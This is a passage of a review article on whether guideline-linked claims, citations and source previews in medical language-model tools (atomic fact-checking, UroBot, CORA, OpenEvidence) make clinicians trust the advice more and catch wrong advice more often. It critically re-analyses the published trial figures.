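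## Guideline-linked claims and source previews in cancer care

The physicians in the myeloma experiment saw a trial and a model's prediction but no guideline. In a guideline, a panel of specialists weighs the available trials and recommends what to do for each kind of patient. Two German teams have built language-model tools that link cancer advice to guideline passages, and both report that clinicians trusted the linked advice more.

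### Checking an answer one claim at a time

A citation after a paragraph may cover only some of its claims, and the reader has to work out which. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) split a language model's answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense alone and can be verified, and check each one against guidelines. One of their examples is that the drug trastuzumab is suitable for HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the tumour cells carry a large amount of the growth-promoting protein HER2.

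The software first cuts guidelines on prostate and breast cancer into overlapping passages of 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model trained on medical abstracts turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings tend to get lists that point in similar directions, and the software compares directions with a formula called cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

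Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each list has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

When a doctor asks a question, the software goes through five steps, using GPT-4o for all the reading and writing:

1. It finds the seven passages most similar to the question and drafts an answer from them.
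2. It splits the draft into claims, typically about seven.
3. It finds seven passages for each claim and uses them to label the claim true or false.
4. It rewrites the false claims and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected claims.

In step 3, the doctor's question also counts as a source, because otherwise a claim about the patient's age would fail when it appears in no guideline. The software can then link each claim to the guideline passage that best matches it.

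### One treatment recommendation

In an invented case, a woman has had surgery for early HER2-positive breast cancer, and her doctor asks which drugs she should have next. The draft answer recommends chemotherapy and two years of trastuzumab, with regular checks of her heart because the drug can weaken it. The software might check four of the claims like this:

| Claim in the draft | Source | Verdict | Claim in the final answer |
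|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has HER2-positive breast cancer | The doctor's question | True | Unchanged |
| Trastuzumab is suitable for this type of cancer | Guideline passage on HER2 | True | Unchanged |
| Treatment with trastuzumab lasts two years | Guideline passage on length of treatment | False | Treatment lasts one year |
| Patients on trastuzumab need heart checks | Guideline passage on side effects | True | Unchanged |

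The doctor receives the corrected answer and can open the passage on treatment length to confirm that it recommends one year. This fits Fok and Weld's account of a useful explanation, because reading one passage is much quicker than searching a long guideline.

But the method checks only the claims in the draft. Suppose the woman already has heart failure and the draft doesn't mention it. All four claims in the final answer would still be true and soundly sourced, so a doctor who checked every link would find nothing wrong, even though the treatment could be dangerous for her.

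The links offer a justification for GPT-4o's recommendation, but they don't show how the model arrived at it, because the software chooses them after the model has written the answer.

### About half the errors got through

Vladika and colleagues tested the method on 215 questions in four sets. They used the validation set to choose the instructions for GPT-4o, so the results on that set probably overstate how well the method works. The test set contained new questions based on the guidelines. The tumour board set came from 40 real patients whose treatment a group of specialists had discussed, and the neurology set came from other researchers.

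| | Validation | Test | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Claims | 428 | 404 | 519 | 474 |
| Wrong claims that the method caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flagged claims that really were wrong | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

Outside the validation set, the method missed about half of the wrong claims. Most claims were right, so it missed few errors in total. But each missed error would reach the doctor with a guideline passage beside it, appearing to have passed a check.

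The paper's abstract reports that the method detected up to 80% of hallucinations, but that figure comes from MedGemma on the validation set. With GPT-4o, the method detected 50% of hallucinations in the validation set, 38% in the test set and 25% in the tumour board set. Each set contained only a handful of hallucinations, so all these percentages are imprecise.

The most impressive result is that half of the tumour board answers improved, although the preprint, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (2025), put the share at 40%. Vladika and colleagues think the method helped more with these answers than with the test set because the cases were complex and no guideline passage contained a ready-made answer. That is plausible, but the raters also differed. Four physicians who did not know each other's verdicts rated the test set,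 whereas one of the lead authors rated the tumour board answers under a colleague's supervision.

The links were less reliable than the corrected text. In the test set, the software ranked the right passage first for 75% of claims and in its top three for 92%. If the tool displayed only the top-ranked passage, an answer with seven claims would have nearly two links to the wrong passage on average. Showing three passages per claim would mostly solve this, but the doctor would have up to 21 passages to read.

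Vladika and colleagues compared their method, which checks an answer against guidelines, with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft. On a benchmark of 20 patient cases, GPT-4o scored 25.4 with its first answers, 26.5 after fact-checking and 28.3 after Self-Refine. Some smaller models gained more from fact-checking. Self-Refine gives the doctor no sources, so the best method for correcting an answer may not be the best one for letting a doctor verify it. The whole fact-checking process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

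### A large rise in trust

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how clinicians respond to cancer treatment recommendations in this form. Six of the trial's eleven authors had also worked on the method. The trial collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians, an average of 21 each.

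The proportion of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% with atomic fact-checking. The trial's effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.94, which means the average rating with fact-checking was 0.94 standard deviations above the baseline average. The standard deviation describes how widely the ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating with fact-checking would be higher than about 83% of the baseline ratings. Researchers usually call an effect size above 0.8 large.

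Other ways of making the recommendations transparent also raised trust, with effect sizes between 0.25 and 0.50. Using the same bell curve, this roughly corresponds to raising the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to between 36% and 45%. If all the effects share one baseline, atomic fact-checking beat the best alternative by about 0.44 (0.94 − 0.50), a worthwhile difference but less than half the headline figure of 0.94.

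The abstract doesn't name the alternatives, which it calls "traditional transparency mechanisms". It describes their effects as a dose-response gradient, which suggests each gave clinicians more information than the last. They could have been confidence scores, written rationales or ordinary lists of references, none of which reliably describes how a model reached its output. The trial is therefore good evidence that clinicians trust checked and linked claims more than other kinds of transparency, but not yet that they trust guidelines more than SHAP values or heatmaps.

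The abstract also doesn't mention whether any recommendations were wrong or whether clinicians opened the links. A clinician may trust a claim because she has read the linked passage and agrees with it, or because she sees a link and assumes that somebody could check it. Either would raise the rating, but only reading the passage protects a patient when the claim is wrong.

### Source previews for urologists

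The other tool, UroBot, answers questions about urology. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, places references within its answers and shows a preview of the source text for each response. Carl, Hetz and colleagues compared it with ChatGPT in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026). Their division at the German Cancer Research Center also ran the melanoma experiments. Thirty urologists assessed the two tools' answers to ten cases of urological cancer:

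| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the recommendation | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiability of the sources | 84% | 35% |

All three differences were highly significant, and the urologists consistently preferred UroBot for accuracy, verifiability and trust. Many of ChatGPT's references would have been useless for checking an answer, because 28% were outdated or did not exist and 83% did not identify a specific section. UroBot gave the guideline subsection and page. A preview makes checking even easier, because the urologist doesn't have to open the guideline and find the page.

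Carl and colleagues conclude that references and previews, combined with retrieval, make sources seem much easier to attribute and verify. That conclusion is sound because it concerns the sources. It is harder to tell whether the references made urologists trust UroBot more, because UroBot also gave better answers and they could have preferred it for its accuracy alone.

An example with invented trust rates shows how large this effect could be. Suppose urologists trust 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and pay no attention to references:

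| | Right answers trusted | Wrong answers trusted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UroBot (73 right, 27 wrong) | 58.4 | 5.4 | 63.8 of 100 |
| ChatGPT (50 right, 50 wrong) | 40 | 10 | 50 of 100 |

UroBot would earn the urologists' trust about 14 more times per 100 answers, even though its references had no effect on them at all.

Some of the 23-point difference in correctness could be an effect of the citations. The urologists assessed correctness themselves while they could see the references, and a precise reference to a guideline page may make a doubtful recommendation seem right.

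Part of the difference is certainly real. The earlier paper on UroBot, *Superhuman performance in urology board questions by an explainable large language model* (2024), describes how its developers connected it to the European Association of Urology's guidelines. Gesundheitsindustrie BW reports that UroBot answered 88.4% of 200 specialist examination questions correctly, 10.8 percentage points more than GPT-4o. Examination questions have fixed answers, so attractive references could not have influenced that score.

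Researchers could separate the two effects by showing urologists the same UroBot answers with and without references and previews, so that any difference in trust would come from the sources. They could also have specialists who had not seen the references decide beforehand which answers were right. More cases would help, because with only ten, one or two unusual questions can shift the results considerably.

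### Four formats for the same reasons

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 general practitioners in China to diagnose patients with abnormal areas in the lung, which can be cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation. The physicians had up to 90 seconds to read each patient's notes before they saw a suggestion from a conversational AI. They could then look at the AI's explanation before choosing one of three diagnoses. The researchers varied how the explanation looked and how reliable the AI was.

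The explanation appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with the key evidence highlighted. None of the formats added evidence about the patient. With each format, every physician diagnosed five patients when the AI was highly reliable and another five when it made more mistakes.

| | Accuracy | Trust (1 to 5) | Seconds, reliable AI | Seconds, less reliable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
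| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 4.17 | 87 | 96 |
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 4.05 | 79 | 107 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 3.53 | 99 | 113 |
| Table | 96.8% | 3.02 | 85 | 91 |

Physicians trusted highlighted text most, though only slightly more than decision trees. Chu and colleagues had predicted that they would trust it least. Highlighted text was also the most popular format, chosen as a favourite by eight of the 22 physicians, who said it was familiar from other chat tools and let them read the case in full. Physicians' trust in medical AI can evidently rise by more than a point on a five-point scale even when they have no new reason to believe the advice.

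Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. The percentages correspond to 6 wrong diagnoses out of 220 with decision trees, 7 with tables, 8 with highlighted text and 10 with flowcharts. With so few mistakes, even a useful explanation could have improved accuracy only slightly. Every condition also included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any format was better than no explanation.

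The AI's reliability affected physicians' trust much more than the format did. Their average trust rating was 4.66 for the reliable version and 2.72 for the less reliable one. They made 11 mistakes in 440 diagnoses with the reliable version and 20 in 440 with the less reliable one. Chu and colleagues don't report how many of the AI's suggestions were wrong, but if the less reliable version was wrong in just one case in five, physicians saw 88 wrong suggestions and rejected at least 68.

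These physicians usually knew the right diagnosis, so they could probably tell when the AI was wrong. Their trust then followed the AI's quality, as it should. This might not happen in a difficult cancer case, where a doctor consults the AI because she is unsure of the answer.

Format and reliability did not interact significantly in the trust ratings, so the experiment found no sign that highlighted text raised trust only when the AI was more reliable. Physicians using decision trees took 28 seconds longer per case when the AI was less reliable, compared with 6 seconds longer for those using tables. Chu and colleagues suggest that physicians spent the extra time on verification, but their diagnoses were not measurably better.

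### What a rise in trust can show

Trust matters because clinicians tend to ignore tools they distrust, even when the advice is good. If the recommendations in the atomic fact-checking trial were sound, most clinicians initially distrusted good advice (baseline trust was 26.9%), and linked claims overcame much of that distrust. Trust ratings can also reveal that a display is confusing or that its sources seem weak.

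An average rating can't show whether clinicians became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose they rate 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and trust 27 of them without links and 67 with links, close to the percentages in the trial. Very different patterns could produce that rise:

| | Right recommendations trusted | Wrong recommendations trusted | Total |
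|---|---|---|---|
| Without links | 22 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 27 |
| Links expose errors | 65 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 67 |
| Links make all advice more convincing | 54 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 67 |
| Links hide errors | 49 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 67 |

The trial's headline figures would be the same whether links exposed errors or hid them. A hospital would have good reason to adopt links that exposed errors, but if links hid errors, clinicians would trust more than three times as many wrong recommendations as before.

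Reporting trust separately for right and wrong recommendations would distinguish these patterns, but it wouldn't show what clinicians do with the recommendations. A doctor may trust a recommendation in general but reject it for a patient with heart failure. Her trust may also grow more than her understanding of the evidence, as Hussain and colleagues found with the validation check in the myeloma experiment.

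NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked on six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious mistakes deliberately inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI. Those who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial did not test whether sources would have reduced the harm from wrong advice.

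A trial of linked claims could combine the two approaches. Oncologists would choose a treatment, see a correct or incorrect AI recommendation with or without links, and then choose again. Comparing their first and second choices would give relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Some incorrect recommendations should contradict the linked guideline, such as two years of trastuzumab where the passage recommends one. Others should contain only true claims but overlook something about the patient, such as heart failure. Oncologists who read the linked passages should be better able to spot the contradictions, but links might make the omissions harder to notice. Chanda and colleagues have already measured how physicians rely on correct and incorrect answers that come with citations.

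## Citations and the acceptance of wrong advice

Chanda and colleagues built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant) to study how cited sources affect physicians' decisions. CORA answers dermatology questions and shows the passages it used for each answer. Physicians answered every question before and after seeing CORA's answer, so the results show both how often they switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one (RAIR) and how often they kept a right answer when CORA's was wrong (RSR).

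### How CORA finds its sources

In an invented case, a woman has rosacea, a common skin disease of the face. Her skin is constantly red, but she has no spots. Her physician wants to know which treatment to apply. For questions like this, CORA searches 72 European guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook in five steps:

1. A language model plans the search. It chooses where to look and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
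2. The software fetches the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query.
3. The language model judges whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. If they discuss rosacea only in general, for instance, it notes that treatments for redness are missing, rewrites the query and searches again. It can search up to three times.
4. A ranking program sorts the passages and keeps the best ten.
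5. A second language model chooses one of the possible answers, using only those ten passages, and lists the ones it used.

The physician sees the chosen answer and the listed passages, but no reasoning that connects them.

CORA searches before it has an answer, so its search is less one-sided than the Clinical Evidence Engine's search about autism, where the query already contained the suggested diagnosis. But the last step can still hide contrary evidence. If one of the ten passages recommends brimonidine gel for redness and the model chooses ivermectin cream instead, it doesn't have to list the brimonidine passage, so the physician may never see it.

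The answer also may not depend on the passages. In the physician experiment, the answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model. On 2,207 multiple-choice questions, the passages raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, so it could probably have answered most of the questions from its training alone. The gain was larger, 10.9 points, on questions about cases published after the model's training. For ordinary examination questions, CORA's citations may often justify an answer that the model would have given without the passages.

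The physicians saw only questions for which CORA had classified its evidence as sufficient, as it did for 2,207 of 4,855 multiple-choice questions (45%). In a clinic, physicians would also ask questions that don't pass this check, and CORA's sources for those would presumably be weaker.

### 46 physicians and 736 decisions

The 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

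1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. CORA's answer appeared with its sources. For each source, the physician answered the question "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?"
3. The physician kept or changed the first answer.

The researchers told the physicians to judge the sources separately from whether they believed CORA's answer. They hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not affect the ratings, and they highlighted the relevant sentences to save reading time. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

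Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The published counts allow a full breakdown:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of those 23 changes, 17 followed wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physicians' right answers, but they changed them, perhaps because a passage confused them or by mistake.

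RAIR was 110 of 171 (64.3%) and RSR was 31 of 48 (64.6%). Physicians therefore missed 61 correct answers by not adopting right advice, and lost 17 by giving up a right answer when the advice was wrong. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who always accepted its answer would have scored 87.5%, and there was no complementary performance.

### Sources that seem to support the answer

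Chanda and colleagues then split the decisions by whether the physician had rated at least one source as supporting CORA's answer:

| Physician's rating of the sources | Adopted right advice (RAIR) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

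Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer rarely made a mistake by following it, but they also rejected two thirds of its correct advice. Physicians who judged a source supportive adopted CORA's answer 77% of the time when it was right, but they gave up their own correct answer almost as often when CORA was wrong (15 of 23 cases, or 65%). With so few wrong answers from CORA, that difference could easily be due to chance.

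Their ratings did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. CORA was right in 92.9% of cases where most of them saw support for its answer, and in 65.8% of the others. These percentages imply that CORA gave 24 wrong answers, and that most of the physicians saw support for 11 of them. A physician who checks the sources can therefore expect to notice a lack of support for about half of CORA's mistakes.

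Fok and Weld's objection to grading reliance by outcome applies here. Among the decisions in the table where a physician saw support, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so following CORA was clearly the better choice. Even where physicians saw no support, CORA was right 50 times and they were right 25. But the 15 bad changes looked just like good ones to the physicians who made them.

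### How a wrong answer can look supported

Chanda and colleagues explain that a source can be about the right disease and drug but lack the evidence that would make the answer correct. The rosacea case shows how this could happen.

The physician first chooses brimonidine, which temporarily reduces redness. CORA chooses ivermectin, which treats the spots that some people with rosacea have, and cites a guideline passage. The passage correctly states that ivermectin cream is an effective treatment for rosacea and clears spots better than an older drug. The physician sees the right disease, the suggested drug and a good result, so she rates the passage as supporting CORA's answer and changes her own.

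But this patient has no spots. The passage supports the statement "ivermectin works for rosacea", but that doesn't answer the physician's question. To notice the problem, she has to compare the patients in the passage with her own and ask how ivermectin compares with brimonidine for redness, and nothing on the screen prompts her to do either. The trial in the autism case had the same weakness.

Chanda and colleagues propose requiring an explicit check before a physician can change an answer. This looks insufficient, because the physicians in their experiment had to rate every source first and still gave up 15 right answers. It might work better to ask physicians whether the source favours CORA's answer over their own. In the rosacea case, that question would lead the physician to look for evidence on brimonidine. Chanda and colleagues also suggest warning users when the search found little,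 and marking whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. Marking sources this way would directly address the rosacea mistake, if the software could distinguish the two.

### Did the citations cause the mistakes?

Chanda and colleagues write in their abstract that physicians' resistance to wrong answers "fell from 92% to 34.8%" when the answers appeared supported. These percentages compare two different groups of decisions rather than measuring a drop in anyone's resistance, and the physicians themselves determined which group each decision belonged to. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary citation support experimentally.

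Physicians rated the sources after they had seen CORA's answer. A physician unsure of her own answer may have found CORA's convincing and then read the sources generously, while one who was certain may have dismissed both. An example with invented numbers shows that these reactions could produce a similar split even if the citations had no effect.

In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions, the physician is right and the AI is wrong every time. In half of them the physician is unsure and switches to the AI's answer 70% of the time. In the other half she is sure and switches 10% of the time. Physicians rate a source as supportive in 80% of cases when they are unsure and in 20% when they are sure.

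| Rating | Unsure physicians | Sure physicians | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 40 decisions, 28 switches | 10 decisions, 1 switch | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Not supportive | 10 decisions, 7 switches | 40 decisions, 4 switches | 39 of 50 (78%) |

RSR is much lower where the source seems supportive, although every physician would have made the same choice without it. The real gap was wider (35% versus 92%), so doubt alone could explain all of it only if it were very closely related to the ratings. It seems more likely that the citations had some effect and that the split exaggerates it.

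Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap, even with only 48 decisions, because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They run from 17% to 53% with perceived support and from 79% to 100% without it. These intervals allow for differences between physicians, but they do not account for differences between questions. Most questions had answers from three physicians, so a few very misleading ones could have contributed a large share of the 15 mistakes. The questions also came from public examination collections, so some answers marked correct may have been wrong or out of date. In that case, a current guideline could really have supported the answer counted as CORA's mistake.

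The 92% is also a poor baseline because it comes from physicians who saw citations and found that they did not support the answer, which is itself a warning that the answer may be wrong. Without any citations, the same physicians might have kept fewer of their right answers. Citations could therefore have raised RSR when they looked weak and lowered it when they looked strong, so the overall effect could be in either direction. Determining the direction would have required a group that saw CORA's answers without sources.

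Such a group would also have shown how much of the 11.8-point gain in accuracy came from the citations. Most of it might have come from CORA's answers without the citations, or from a second look at each question. The study also had no group that used guidelines or search tools without AI.

The CORA experiment also included no model-internal explanation, so it gives no evidence about which kind of explanation would have prevented more mistakes. For a language model, such an explanation could highlight the words in the question that most affected the answer. In the rosacea case, the highlights might have shown the physician that the words "no spots" had hardly affected the answer, which she could not learn from the guideline passage. They might also have puzzled her, as the heatmaps puzzled the neurosurgeons.

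Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately. Right and wrong answers would each appear with a source that really supports the answer, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no source. The experiments would have to omit wrong answers with supporting sources, since no source can really support a wrong answer. They could also add a group with highlighted words.

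Such an experiment needs a lot of wrong advice. In the CORA study, only 48 of 736 decisions (6.5%) counted towards RSR, so collecting 200 that count would take about 3,100 decisions. If half of the AI's answers were wrong and physicians handled them as they did in the study, about 770 decisions would be enough. But physicians might then notice how often the AI was wrong and become warier than they would be in practice.

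### Why people trust a cited answer

Experiments with the general public have varied the citations people see. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations got relevant links from a web search. Others got links picked at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about cooking.

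Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, which suggests that people respond more to the presence of a source than to the amount of evidence.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, and Chanda and colleagues repeat this, but the evidence is weak. In the statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. Random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13 points, and the paper does not test whether this gain differs from zero. The published analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. The safer conclusion is that relevant citations raised trust a little and random ones raised it less, if at all.

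Few people looked at the links closely enough to tell the two kinds apart. Participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and a check meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. People who checked trusted the answers less. This doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because doubt may have led them to check, as Ding and colleagues expected.

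Ding and colleagues did not assess whether the chatbot's answers were right, so their experiment can't show whether people were wrong to trust them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied both the sources and the correctness of the answer. They gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system answered half of the questions wrongly. Its answers came alone, with three links, with a written explanation or with both:

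| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Written explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Written explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as prose explanations did in the chest X-ray experiment. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was highest with links alone (53%, compared with 48% for the explanation and 45% for the bare answer).

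The links probably helped because they led to accurate pages. Anyone who opened a page on Brazil's population could see that the country has about half of the continent's people. CORA's physicians had a harder task when the advice was wrong, because the passage could be accurate without settling the question. A source helps readers catch a wrong answer when it contradicts that answer and they read the part that does.

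In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but opened none. The participants who opened links chose to do so, and may have been more careful to begin with.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted the answer. In the Brazil question, the AI's wrong answer was "yes", but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Across the three questions with such contradictions, 70% of people agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

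Links can also lead to the calculation behind a claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, a 2026 paper on chatbots that analyse data, tested citations that let readers open the steps and results behind each statement. Online participants judged correct statements more accurate, and incorrect ones less accurate, with the citations than with no explanation. They also judged incorrect statements less accurate with the citations than with the program code, probably because the steps were easier to read. These citations are closer to a model-internal explanation than CORA's are, since they show where the statement came from.

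### Evidence in the same window

People may open evidence more often if they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Participants could click to open two documents the AI had used, in the same window. They also saw how certain the AI was, and two thirds saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

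The AI judged false, with 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. One document showed that the claim came from a shortened quotation. The original said that a windmill on a good site could take three years or less to generate the energy used to build it, and that sentence alone was enough for a reader to confirm the verdict.

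This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Neither kind of written explanation significantly changed these rates. The alternative was to "do more research", which is an easier way to decline wrong advice than committing to a different answer. The 35.7% is therefore not comparable with the much higher rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

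The experiment shows that people will look at evidence that is easy to reach. It doesn't show that the evidence made them reject wrong verdicts, because everyone could open the documents and there was no group without access to compare them with. Being told how certain the AI was may also have helped, since participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the others.

Participants seem to have used the written explanations in place of some of the documents. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Participants who trusted the AI more also reported using the explanations more and the documents less, although both correlations were weak. If the same held for a clinical tool, physicians more inclined to follow wrong advice would be less likely to open the source that could correct it.

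Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, as Chanda and colleagues did. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and found documents with statistics more credible, although nothing showed where the statistics came from. Medical passages are full of numbers, so the same habit could make a passage about the wrong patients look like stronger evidence than it is. Physicians should be better than online participants at judging such numbers, but the experiment included no physicians.

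An early version of the task had no time limit and asked people whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI. To make people pay attention to the AI, the researchers limited them to five minutes per claim and asked about the AI's verdict instead. Given enough time and readable evidence, people may prefer to work out the answer themselves, but few clinicians have five minutes to spend on each AI suggestion.

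### A traffic light beside the advice

If physicians can't always tell from a source that the advice is wrong, a tool could warn them directly. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had AI training. Qazi also led the earlier trial of deliberately flawed GPT-4o suggestions.

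Each physician worked on six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. A control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to show physicians roughly how often to expect a mistake. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The software calculated this rating by averaging those of three language models from different families.

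Reviewers blinded to group assignment scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the true benefit could be very small. The study compared randomised groups directly, which the CORA experiment did not.

The abstract gives one score for all six cases. If the cues helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points. But a green light may also have led physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored, which would raise RAIR and leave RSR unchanged. The trial tested both cues together, so the benefit could have come from either.

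The traffic light works like a second opinion given without reasons, so its value depends on whether the rating models make different mistakes from ChatGPT. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, and other language models may recognise a planted error more easily than one a language model makes by itself. If all the models had learned the same outdated advice about rosacea, they would rate it highly and the light would be green. A fair test would use real mistakes, including some that the rating models share, and would show the light with and without the cited passage.

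## Whether citations in medical AI tools support the claims they accompany

Researchers built CORA for an experiment. OpenEvidence is a commercial tool of the same kind that answers in prose and cites medical literature. US clinicians ask it nearly a million questions a day in everyday practice, and its value to them depends heavily on whether the cited papers support its answers.

### OpenEvidence in everyday use

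The best usage figures come from a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 and summarised in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. It covers about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 in that time. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, the average user asked 39.5 questions in June 2026, or almost 28 million in total. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the study.

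OpenEvidence (2026) claimed more in a March press release, stating that most practising US physicians use the tool every day. Physicians made up 58% of the clinicians in the *JAMA* study. If the same was true of the June users, about 411,000 physicians used the tool at least once that month, compared with roughly a million in practice in the United States.

Physicians asked more often about treatment (33.1% of questions) than about diagnosis (13.9%), and they often asked about specialties other than their own. About 70% of surgeons' questions, for example, were not about surgery. *OpenEvidence* (2026), on the French-language site iamedicale.org, points out that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions. It also warns that physicians find answers hardest to check outside their own field, so they need reliable citations more there.

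OpenEvidence says its answers draw on peer-reviewed literature, including content from partners such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews. How much it searches depends on the model. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that the default model answers in under five seconds, another takes about 30 seconds because it does more rounds of searching, and a third takes about five minutes and returns a full report.

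The tool also labels its sources for physicians, and *OpenEvidence*, a paper on its use by medical students, mentions labels such as "New Research" and "Leading Journal". TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* describes EvidenceGrade, a feature the company added in July 2026. The software first filters out questions that don't depend on evidence, such as requests for definitions or summaries. It then rates each cited paper for quality, certainty and relevance, and grades it from A, for rigorous systematic reviews, to D, which can mean animal or other preclinical research.

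These grades provide the ranking of evidence that Hou and colleagues left to future work on the Clinical Evidence Engine. But each grade applies only to the cited paper, so if an answer misreports a rigorous review, the physician may see an A beside a wrong claim. The grades also don't show which papers the search left out.

### Accuracy and effect on decisions

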